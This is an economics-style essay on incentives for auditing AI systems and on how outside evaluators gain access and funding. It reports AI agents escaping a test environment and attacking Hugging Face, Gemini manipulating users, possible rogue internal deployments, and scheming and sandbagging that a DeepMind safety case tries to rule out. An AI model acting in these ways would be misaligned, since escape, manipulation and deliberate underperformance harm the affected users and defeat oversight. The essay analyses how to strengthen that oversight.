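When costs are unequal, even the best voluntary outcome falls short of the optimum, because it depends on the highest cost rather than the average. Suppose one of the ten cities keeps its records on paper and pays £5,000 for a unit of effort, more than the others pay. It stops at 0.69 units, which catches 50% of forgeries, and the other nine have no reason to do more. At the optimum, all ten would do 1.97 units and catch 86%.

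The cities would not reach that level by agreement alone, because the move would turn the costly city's net gain of £1,500 into a loss of £1,200. Each of the other nine would gain £6,600 instead of £4,300, so they could compensate the costly city and still be better off. Hirshleifer's 1985 correction describes the same conflict for two parties. The efficient level lies somewhere between the level the less willing party wants and the level the other wants, and within that range one party can gain only at the other's expense.

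Larger groups are more likely to include somebody with very high costs, and also somebody with very low ones. Varian concludes that reliability rises with numbers under summation and falls under weakest-link. To see by how much, suppose each city's cost per unit is equally likely to be anything between £1,000 and £5,000. The average chance of missing the fault is then:

| | Two cities | Ten cities |
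|---|---|---|
| Summation, voluntary | 23% | 14% |
| Summation, optimum | 12% | 1.4% |
| Weakest-link, best voluntary outcome | 37% | 46% |
| Weakest-link, optimum | 30% | 30% |

Under summation, the ten cities miss fewer faults than the two cities do, but they fall further short of what they could achieve. Under weakest-link, the ten cities miss more faults than the two.

Work by Cornes and Hartley gives a more serious reason to distrust the favourable result for weakest-link. They studied weaker-link rules that come closer and closer to a pure minimum. When the parties are identical, the voluntary outcome usually approaches one that is worse than the best weakest-link outcome, and it gets worse as the group grows. In their example, each party divides its income between its own spending and the public good. If it values the two equally, it contributes half its income in the best weakest-link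 outcome, whatever the size of the group. As the weaker-link rule approaches a pure minimum, its contribution approaches a third of its income in a group of two and an eleventh in a group of ten.

The difference arises when one party slightly reduces its effort. Under a pure minimum, the total falls by the same amount. Under a weaker-link rule close to the minimum, with everyone starting at the same level, the total falls by only about one *n*th of that amount. The party saves the same effort under either rule, but suffers far less of the damage under the weaker-link rule.

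Forgers could easily produce this situation. If the gang can't tell ten similar cities apart, it may spread its applications evenly, and a city that checks a little less exposes the fund only to forgeries sent there, a tenth of the total. Each city stops when *v* × e^(−*F*) ÷ *n* = *c*. With the same stakes and costs as before, two cities would catch 80% of forgeries and five would catch 50%. Ten would not check at all, although catching 90% would still be best for everyone. These percentages come from applying Cornes and Hartley's reasoning to Varian's payoffs, and they suggest that a funder should not rely on self-interest merely because a task looks like weakest-link.

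### Best-shot

If the cities' audits overlap completely, only the most thorough one counts. In Varian's model, one city does 2.30 units of auditing and the others do none. That city catches the fault 90% of the time, while the optimum is 99%. The totals are the same as under summation, so Varian treats the two cases as equivalent.

They match because each unit of effort costs the same as the last. Under summation, 2.30 units cost £2,300 whether one city does all the work or ten share it, so losing the ability to share doesn't raise the total cost.

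Hirshleifer expected free riding to be worst under best-shot, and his 1985 correction assumes rising marginal costs, meaning that each additional unit of effort costs more than the one before. Rising costs are enough to produce his ranking in this example. Suppose *x* units of effort cost a city *x*²/2 thousand pounds. The first half-unit then costs £125, and going from 1.5 units to 2 costs £875. Costs might rise this way if the city's only competent engineer has to drop increasingly important work.

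| Rule | Chance of a catch, voluntary | Chance of a catch, optimum | Combined net gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link, best outcome | 83% | 83% | £0 |
| Summation | 97% | 99.5% | £2,100 |
| Best-shot | 83% | 97% | £9,900 |

Under summation each city does about a third of a unit, which is the cheap part. Under best-shot one city has to do the expensive part as well, and its only reward for that is its own £10,000. Best-shot is far worse when measured by lost money or by faults that get through and shouldn't. Summation is worse when measured by how many times too frequent misses are, which is 6.5 under summation and about 5 under best-shot.

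Unequal stakes can make best-shot worse even when each unit costs the same. If the largest city has £20,000 at stake and a smaller city has already done 2.30 units, then under summation the largest would add 0.7 units to raise the chance of a catch from 90% to 95%. Under best-shot, it can't add to the smaller city's audit. It would have to do all 3.0 units itself, spending £3,000 for an improvement worth £1,000 to it, so it does nothing.

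Varian says that only the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost will contribute. Cornes and Hartley, in a more general treatment, allow another party to be the lone contributor if its effort is good enough that nobody else wants to replace it. In this example, any city with at least a little over £5,000 at stake could be the one that audits. If a city near that limit did the audit, the chance of a catch would be only 80%, and the largest city would accept that rather than do the audit itself.

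Cornes and Hartley also show that a gift can determine who contributes. In their example, two parties each have an income of 8, and each party's payoff is what it spends on itself multiplied by the amount of the public good. If the first party contributes alone, it gives 4, and the payoffs are 16 for it and 32 for the other. If it first gives 4 to the other party, the other becomes rich enough to be the only possible contributor and contributes 6. The payoffs are then 24 and 36, so the first party gains by giving away half its income. The gift has this effect because a richer party wants more of the public good, which Varian's model leaves out.

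A better-shot rule, under which smaller efforts still count for something, does not necessarily lead more parties to contribute. For one common form of preferences, Cornes and Hartley find that a rule close enough to best-shot has almost exactly the same voluntary outcomes as best-shot itself, with a single contributor in each. When the rule is somewhat further from best-shot, several parties may contribute together, but any smaller group of them could also sustain an outcome and would supply more in total. A funder who counts the organisations taking part in an audit could therefore misjudge how much oversight they supply.

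### An audit that nobody can buy in part

So far, effort could take any value, but many audits have to be done whole or not at all, perhaps because half a security review gives no answer. Suppose one complete audit is certain to find the fault, costs £1,000, and is worth £10,000 to each city. Each city would rather pay for the audit than go without it, but would prefer that another city paid. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this situation the volunteer's dilemma in 1985.

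If everyone knows which city will do the audit, that city pays for it, the others don't, and none of them wants to change. There are ten such outcomes, one for each city. The cities have a problem when nothing singles one of them out and they must decide at the same time without talking. The only outcome that treats them all alike is for each city to audit with the same probability, set so that auditing and waiting are equally attractive to the others.

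A city that audits is sure of £9,000. A city that waits gets £10,000 unless all the others wait too. The two are equal when the chance that all the others wait is *c*/*v*, or 10%. With two cities, each therefore waits 10% of the time, and the chance that nobody audits is 10% of 10%, or 1%. With ten cities, the nine others must all wait 10% of the time, which means that each waits 77% of the time. The chance that nobody audits is then 77% of 10%, or 7.7%. In general it is

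(*c*/*v*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1))

The chance that nobody carries out an audit rises towards 10% as the group of potential auditors grows, because each one becomes more willing to leave it to the others.

The cities also waste money on duplicate audits. With ten cities, an average of 2.26 audits take place. The cities' expected combined gain is £90,000, compared with £99,000 if exactly one city audited. About £7,700 of the £9,000 difference is lost when no city audits, and about £1,300 is spent on extra audits. A rota would recover nearly all of the £9,000 at almost no cost.

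When stakes are unequal, this outcome oddly makes the city with less to lose more likely to audit. Suppose one city has £20,000 at stake and the other has £10,000. To keep the larger city undecided, the smaller one must wait only 5% of the time, while the larger waits 10% of the time. The arithmetic is correct but doubtful as a prediction, because in practice both cities would probably expect the larger one to audit. That outcome is also voluntary, and it leaves no risk of a missed audit.

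If the cities decide in a known order and can see what the earlier ones did, one of them always audits. The last city will pay £1,000 rather than lose £10,000, and the others know this, so they leave the audit to it. A funder could rely on this only if one city is definitely last, has a real stake, and has enough time left to do the work.

If the audit instead costs £30,000, no city will pay for it voluntarily, because it is worth only £10,000 to each, even though it is worth £100,000 to the ten together. Having the cities decide in turn doesn't help, since the last one won't pay either. Even with a hundred cities, which would together gain £1 million from the audit, none would buy it alone.

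Inequality helps here. If one city had £37,000 at stake and the other nine had £7,000 each, the total would still be £100,000, but the large city would buy the £30,000 audit itself. Ten equal cities would have to contribute £3,000 each, and some might hold back in the hope that the rest would cover the bill. For an expensive, indivisible audit, the first thing to find out is therefore whether any single party stands to gain more than the full price. The number of parties that would benefit helps determine whether the audit is worth buying, but it does not predict whether anyone will buy it.

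### Moving first

When parties can choose how much effort to make, the order in which they act can reduce the total. Suppose efforts add up, and one city has £20,000 at stake and another has £10,000. If they choose at the same time, the larger city does 3.0 units of work and they catch the fault 95% of the time. If the larger city goes first and can't return to the job later, it does better by doing nothing, because the smaller city will then do 2.30 units. That gives the larger city 90% of its £20,000, or £18,000, whereas doing the work itself would leave it with £16,000. It would choose to work only if it had at least about £49,000 at stake, nearly five times as much as the smaller city.

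If the smaller city goes first, it does nothing, and the larger one does the full 3.0 units. Varian shows that under summation, sequential choice never produces more reliability than simultaneous choice and sometimes produces less. If parties must act in turn, the one with the lower ratio of benefit to cost should go first. The model implies that a fundraiser should ask everyone at once, or at least not begin with the donor who would give most if left alone. Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) studied this model in the laboratory in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*.

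AI oversight often runs in an order that is unfavorable under Varian's result. The developer tests first, and it may well have the most at stake and the lowest costs, since it already has the model and the engineers. If it expects buyers and third-party evaluators to test thoroughly afterwards, it can leave them work it would otherwise do. An evaluator could partly reverse the order by announcing a fixed testing budget before the developer sets its own. This inference holds only if the developer believes that the evaluator won't make up for work the developer skips.

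Varian treats best-shot like summation here, so the party that goes first can again choose to be the free rider. Under weakest-link, acting in turn helps. The first party knows that the second will match its effort, up to the level the second would choose for itself, so it chooses the lower of their two preferred levels. This eliminates the many poor outcomes and leaves only the best one. Cities that share a fund would do well to let one of them publish its standard before the others set theirs.

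The order of moves also mattered in the laboratory. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) suggested that the variety of rules is one reason people free ride far less than traditional theory predicts. Their subjects came closer to the predictions when they took turns than when they made simultaneous, sealed bids, which Harrison and Hirshleifer considered more demanding.

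Varian's analysis suggests why the sealed bids were harder. Under weakest-link, a player who acts second sees how much effort to match, and under best-shot, they see whether more effort is needed. A player with a sealed bid has to guess, and two reasonable guesses can produce a bad result. Organisations that check an AI system without sharing their plans are closer to the sealed-bid procedure, so the results from sequential play probably overstate how well they would do.

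The confirmation isn't all good news for oversight either. Theory predicts a great deal of free riding under best-shot, so subjects who behave as predicted are leaving the work to somebody else. The experimenter also set the payoffs and the rule of the game, both of which people who oversee an AI system usually have to find out.

### Assumptions that fit AI oversight poorly

For AI oversight, the least realistic assumption in these models is probably that the people who decide how much to check also bear the harm. A family that loses its housing benefit has far more at stake than the city that miscalculated it, but has no access to the system. If the fault would cost families £900,000 on top of the cities' £100,000, the optimal chance of missing it is 0.1%. The cities would still stop checking at 10%, so misses would be a hundred times too frequent instead of ten times. A party can even lose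 when a fault is found, as a developer does when the fault delays a sale. Its *v* is then negative, and it will not look for faults even if checks become cheaper.

The payoff also assumes that every fault caught gets fixed. If the developer corrects only half of the faults that others report, a catch is worth £5,000 to each city instead of £10,000. Under summation, the cities then check only enough to have an 80% chance of catching a fault, so only 40% of faults get fixed, compared with 90% if correction were certain. Slow or unreliable repairs therefore leave known faults in place and also make it less worthwhile to look for others. Frequent updates also reduce the incentive to look. If a fault would cost a city £10,000 over a year but the developer is going to replace the model in six months, finding it is worth at most about £5,000.

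In Varian's model, the parties know one another's costs and stakes, and in the sequential version they also see one another's effort. Organisations that test AI systems may publish what they found without revealing how hard they looked. If each of ten cities believes that the other nine are already doing 2.30 units, none of them checks anything, and the chance of a catch is zero instead of 90%. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, study weakest-link when parties know their own costs of contributing but not those of others. Even when the parties look identical beforehand, several outcomes are possible, and the best of them is inefficient. Varian's finding that identical parties have no shortfall under weakest-link therefore depends on their knowing that they are identical.

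Another doubtful assumption is that each unit of effort helps a little and the first helps most. An outside tester who sees only the AI system's answers might work for months without finding a fault that an engineer with access to its internal records would find in a day. Until the tester gets that access, more effort may achieve almost nothing. Such a task is more like the £30,000 audit than Varian's model, and perhaps nobody will start it even when the total benefit is large.

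Some omissions make the forecasts too pessimistic. The cities in these examples meet only once, whereas real cities deal with the same developer and with each other for years, and can refuse to help a neighbour that never does its share. Many reviewers also look for faults out of professional pride, or because a court might hold their employer liable for missing one. In the model, these motives would appear as a higher *v* or a lower *c*. A funder who can observe how much checking already happens should therefore trust that observation over the formulas, and use the formulas mainly to judge how the amount would change if the group grew, the costs rose or somebody else began to pay.

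## When one capable auditor is enough

One good audit can protect everyone who uses an AI system, but only if four conditions hold:

1. The fault lies in a single model that they all share.
2. Finding the fault takes skill or access that few people have.
3. Weaker auditors would find nothing that the best one misses.
4. Somebody can act on the finding for everyone, usually the developer by changing the model.

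These conditions follow from the definition of best-shot rather than from research on AI. They matter because a funder who believes a task is best-shot will give most of the money to one auditor. If weaker auditors do notice things that the best one misses, several auditors would have caught more.

Testing frontier models before release is the most promising candidate for best-shot oversight. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, and only a few companies build them.

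### What outside testers have found

The British government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), reports that when the institute tested GPT-5 in 2025, it found over a dozen weaknesses that people could have exploited to make biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before release. Every later user of GPT-5 benefited, as did everyone a misuser might have harmed, though hardly any of them had paid for the test.

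This case fits the best-shot structure well. The faults were in one model, and the developer could remove them for everybody at once. The necessary skill was also scarce, since government institutes have national security information that the companies lack, as Granados Hernández notes. But the institute made a difference only for the faults that OpenAI's own testers and other evaluators would have missed, and there could be well under a dozen of those.

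Smaller organisations can also find faults that matter. Founders Pledge, a charity that funds such work, reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found Google's Gemini manipulating users into endorsing mass violence, although the model refused when asked directly to do so. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut the rate at which Gemini complied on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge was explaining its $500,000 grant to FAR.AI, so it had a reason to present the work favourably. Still, the best auditor for a fault may be whoever thinks to look for it, and a funder can't always know in advance who that will be.

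Some important faults are not in the released model. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before it sells it, and the danger may depend on how well the company monitors it. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it was preparing to work inside AI companies, but the timing supports it, because a test just before release cannot prevent harm that has already happened.

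An auditor's skill, unlike a finding, can carry over from one company to another. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026). One team could compare all four companies, but a fault it found at one would still need correcting there and might be absent from the other three.

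### Three months with a safety case

It is harder to establish whether weaker auditors add nothing. A review of work by Google DeepMind suggests that they sometimes add a lot.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

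*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside review of this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

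The reviewers first looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm without unusual stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both were accidents in which nobody had to hide anything, because ordinary controls failed to stop a change made with privileged access. A model with similar access may therefore not need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause such harm deliberately.

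They also found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they had to supply their own definition. DeepMind had said that the case covered "internal deployment", but not whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

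The reviewers' criticism of human oversight builds on a list of possible weaknesses that DeepMind had already published. The reviewers found gaps in an argument but did not show that Gemini was dangerous, and they report no correction by DeepMind.

Even so, this review fits a better-shot rule, which allows for weaker efforts, more closely than a pure best-shot rule. DeepMind's authors knew far more about Gemini than the reviewers did, and some of the reviewers had never worked on a safety case before. Under a pure best-shot rule, three months of part-time work by a less informed team should have added nothing. The reviewers' work did add something, because they knew about accidents in other industries and set out to show that the system was unsafe.

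Limited access restricted what the reviewers could achieve. They did not know whether the "model" in the safety case included tools and long-term memory, and they spent part of their time reconstructing analyses that DeepMind might already have had. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. Extra reviewers without better access would probably have repeated much of the reconstruction.

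### Money, people and days

Until recently, money was the obvious constraint on outside testing, but funding has grown quickly. CNBC (2026) reported that METR had announced commitments of around $71 million over the six months to August 2026, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024.

The increase is probably smaller than those figures suggest, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced that about $17 million of a $38 million philanthropic programme would support work at METR, which was more than all the contributions METR recorded for the year. Comparing the later commitments with what METR said it could use avoids part of this problem. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of the organisation's three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in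 2026, or about $15 million in total. The later commitments came to nearly five times that amount.

METR gets its money from individuals, foundations, pooled charitable funds and the UK AI Security Institute, with a small part coming from a contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but the companies give it extensive free use of their models. Other evaluators have different backers. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026.

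Skilled people are now harder to get than money, at least for METR. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that it has fewer than 50 full-time staff and that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers. According to an estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. If METR and its competitors hire from the same small pool, a grant to one may partly move auditors between organisations rather than add new ones.

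Evaluators also get little time with the models. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine its Astra model before release but got only four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, says outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

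An evaluator given a fifth of the recommended time may produce much less than a fifth of the findings, because it first has to learn how the system behaves, build suitable tests and rule out mistakes in them. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the four days it had. A larger grant would not have given it more time, because OpenAI set the schedule.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 two developers offered to relax this limit. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included working with independent auditors or evaluators.

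Anthropic began with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic agreed to pay Accenture directly while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies had also announced a separate business partnership in December 2025, and that a group of evaluators signed an open letter against such ties.

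METR followed in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff got company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They could publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and model architecture. METR was the only evaluator at the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

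In November METR reported on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories described in October. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

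METR could at least say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. So a reader can learn what METR concluded but can't check much of the reasoning. The report may still be enough to get a fault fixed, since Anthropic has seen everything. It is much less useful to another auditor trying to repeat the work, or to a regulator deciding whether Anthropic's response was adequate.

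OpenAI took longer. In October it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called the four organisations good choices but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge.

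The terms differ by evaluator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes several of the restrictions.

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI can withhold some information and selects the staff whom Apollo may interview |
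| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Only pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish |

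Interviews and informal conversations matter because an outsider does not know what to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She complains that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

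By late November 2026, outside evaluators had far more access than the few days they had usually been given before a release. Neither company had given them complete freedom to publish what they learned, and no law required either company to continue the arrangement.

### Concentrating the money

If a task is best-shot, a funder should pay for one deep audit rather than several shallow ones. Suppose a funder has $5 million, and each unit of effort costs $1 million and catches 63% of the faults that remain, as in the earlier formula. Ten auditors with $500,000 each would each catch 39% of the faults. If they all caught the same faults, their combined total would also be 39%. One auditor with the whole $5 million would catch 99.3%.

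If the ten auditors instead work independently, together they also catch 99.3%. So in this model, concentrating the money does no worse as long as each unit costs the same wherever the funder buys it. Concentrating it becomes a mistake when one organisation's cost per unit rises as it grows, or when the organisation has a blind spot that more effort doesn't remove. METR's trouble with hiring is a sign of rising costs, and the DeepMind review shows that even well-informed specialists have blind spots. These are good reasons to support a few strong evaluators rather than only one, but not to divide the money equally among all applicants.

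A grant also has to be large enough to fund a better audit than any that would happen without it. If a developer's own team already does three units of work, an outside team with the same methods and access adds nothing by doing one or two. The funder could instead pay for something the developer's team lacks, such as expertise in biological weapons.

### Naming the auditor

Money alone doesn't determine who does an audit. When several organisations could each do it, they may all wait for another to act or all do the same work, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Laboratory experiments suggest that people coordinate more easily when it is clear whose turn it is.

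Prasnikar and Roth, in *Considerations of Fairness and Strategy* (1992), used the payoffs from Harrison and Hirshleifer's best-shot experiment. Two players chose in turn how many units to provide, and only the larger number counted. Each unit cost its provider 82 cents. The first unit was worth a dollar to each player, and every further unit was worth 5 cents less than the one before. A player who has to act alone provides four units, because the fourth is worth 85 cents and the fifth only 80. If the first player provides nothing, the second therefore provides four and earns 42 cents, while the first earns $3.70.

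When both players knew each other's payoffs, the first movers learned over repeated rounds to provide nothing, and the second movers generally paid, even though this result was very unequal. Prasnikar and Roth found much more equal outcomes in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. A sense of fairness does not seem to reliably prevent free riding under best-shot once everyone can see who will have to act.

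This is only partly reassuring for oversight. The second player provides four units, but twelve would be best for the pair, since the twelfth is worth 45 cents to each player and so 90 cents to both together. Providing twelve would raise their joint earnings from $4.12 to $7.56. Knowing who has to act solves the problem of nobody doing the audit, but the audit can still be too small. Whoever assigns the job also has to pay for more auditing than the auditor would choose to do alone.

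A written assignment could easily spare evaluators the guesswork that Harrison and Hirshleifer's subjects faced when they chose simultaneously. It should name the organisation, the model, the risk and the reporting deadline, and say who takes over if the organisation declines. A statement such as "The evaluation community will examine biological risks" makes no particular organisation responsible. The experiments involved small sums, and subjects knew what counted as a good contribution, so the results support naming an auditor more strongly than they support any forecast of how much auditing would follow.

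### Guaranteeing access

A well-funded, designated auditor can still fail if the developer decides what it sees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that refuses bad terms loses access, and the developer can invite a less demanding one. In a best-shot structure, this lets the developer choose how good the best audit will be.

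The evidence suggests that a guarantee should set a minimum time with the model, since SecureBio lost a day it had already agreed on. It should cover earlier versions and internal use, because the Hugging Face attack happened before any release. It should also let the evaluator speak to employees the developer did not select, and protect those employees from retaliation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and report the results publicly. This would make gaps easier to see, because any claim the evaluator could not test would appear in the report as untested.

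Barrett and colleagues accept that some information should stay secret, but recommend that a developer state that the hidden evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. If two reviewers from different organisations can see the same restricted material, the public doesn't have to rely on a single auditor's account of it.

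Contracts can provide these rights only while the developer wants them. In July 2026, American legislators introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would give licensed verification organisations a role in checking AI companies, and California has passed laws with a similar aim. Whether every developer should have to undergo an audit is a weakest-link question, while best-shot oversight depends on whether a licence gives auditors the right to examine the model early enough and for long enough to find problems.

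### A pooled fund

The remaining remedy is to separate the auditor's income from the company it audits. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund. Each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they calculate would be roughly $10 million to $50 million, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion.

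An independent nonprofit would run the fund. The fund, rather than the company, would select and pay the assessors, so an assessor could publish an unwelcome report without losing its next fee. Koivula and Tlaie point to Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from it and ignored signs of fraud.

The amounts are reasonable compared with what evaluators now receive. Two companies paying $50 million each would provide more than the $71 million in commitments that METR raised over six months. Splitting the bill among several large companies also brings funding closer to the social optimum than leaving each to buy only as much auditing as suits it.

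But if companies can choose whether to pay, the fund has a free-rider problem of its own. A developer that stays out still benefits when better testing prevents a scandal that would have damaged the whole industry. It also avoids paying for an auditor who may delay its products. A compulsory levy would solve this. Charging it on capital spending would make it grow with the industry, but not necessarily with the risk, because a company could train a dangerous model on modest hardware and pay very little.

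How the fund spends its money matters as much as how it collects it. Companies and evaluators would have a say in its rules, and each evaluator would have a reason to ask for a share. Equal shares would look fair and would suit a summation task, but for a best-shot task they would pay for the ten shallow audits in the example above.

Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate after a set period, so that none becomes too close to one company. In a field with a few dozen organisations, the next assessor may be much weaker than the last. A fund could reduce this risk by rotating the individuals in charge while keeping the same organisation, or by giving the next organisation a smaller audit to practise on first.

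### When the one auditor is wrong

Relying on one auditor is risky even if it is the best available. No organisation covers every danger. Granados Hernández says the UK institute does not, and points to METR's work on autonomous replication and Apollo's on deception as separate specialities. Even within its speciality, an auditor may make mistakes or become too friendly with the company it examines.

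METR illustrates both dangers, largely because it discloses so much about itself. Two of its staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site and so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than that of human researchers. NPR reports that METR has also disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. It shares a research centre with some of their staff, and people on the project in question had close personal relationships with other employees of those companies. A pooled fund would not remove any of these ties.

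It would also be hard to find an expert with no ties to the people being assessed. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, told NPR that people with enough expertise have probably crossed paths with those they assess. An overseer who excludes everyone with such ties may end up with an independent auditor who can't find the fault.

A sensible compromise is to appoint one lead auditor for each risk and have another auditor repeat some of its audits. The lead auditor can build the skill and access that a deep audit needs, and everyone knows whom to blame if the audit doesn't happen. But a list of risks can miss combinations of them. Barrett and colleagues note that DeepMind's categories leave out cases such as a person misusing a model that is also misaligned. If one auditor covers misuse and another covers misalignment, someone has to be responsible for cases that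 involve both.

A repeat audit adds little if the second auditor uses the same tests and talks to the same approved employees. The second team should therefore use different methods, preferably have different funding, and form its own view before reading the lead auditor's report. Barrett and colleagues give similar advice for work within a team, and had each reviewer assess the safety case alone before discussing it.

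Repeating audits can also deter an auditor from hiding what it finds. Suppose an auditor would gain $1 million in future business by suppressing a fault but lose $10 million if the suppression came to light, and a second auditor would find the fault 60% of the time. If a share *r* of audits is repeated at random, the expected loss from suppression is *r* × 0.6 × $10 million, which exceeds the $1 million gain once *r* is above one in six. These figures are invented, and a small evaluator might lose far more from a scandal, so fewer repeats would be enough. The calculation holds only if the auditor cannot predict which audits will be repeated and the second auditor would publish a finding that embarrasses the first.

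Random selection is less suitable for catching honest mistakes because it treats a minor update like a major new model. An overseer with money for a few repeats could assign some at random and the rest to the models whose failure would do the most harm. If a repeat finds serious faults that the lead auditor missed, the overseer learns that the task was not purely best-shot and can pay for a second full audit next time.

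## When many small efforts add up

Some faults in AI systems occur too rarely in any single organisation for it to notice them. Suppose the housing-benefit system gets 2% of decisions wrong in general but 8% wrong when the applicant writes in Somali, and each of 30 cities handles ten such applications a year. Each city should expect 0.8 wrong decisions a year instead of 0.2, and has a 43% chance of seeing none. Across the 30 cities there will be about 24 wrong decisions, compared with the 6 expected at the general rate. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Each city supplies about a thirtieth of the evidence, so detecting the fault follows the summation rule.

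An auditor who thought of testing Somali applications could find this fault alone in a day. Summation matters most for the faults that nobody has thought of testing for. It requires three conditions:

1. The faults, or the signs of one fault, are scattered across uses, languages and places.
2. Each observer sees only a few of them.
3. Somebody can pool the reports.

These conditions follow from the definition of summation, and without them the task becomes more like best-shot. If everybody meets the same fault, one good demonstration is enough. If the developer can read the records of every decision in every city, it can do the whole job by itself. If the cities never share their evidence, it is only as good as the largest collection that any one of them holds.

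### Complaints, databases, events and bounties

User reports easily meet the first two conditions, since users bring an AI system more languages and purposes than any test team could. But people report only what they can recognise as a fault. An applicant notices a letter full of nonsense, while a family underpaid by £40 a week may believe the letter. The number of complaints also doesn't show how common a fault is. Twenty-four complaints about Somali applications are alarming out of 300 applications and reassuring out of 30,000, and usually only the cities or the developer know the total.

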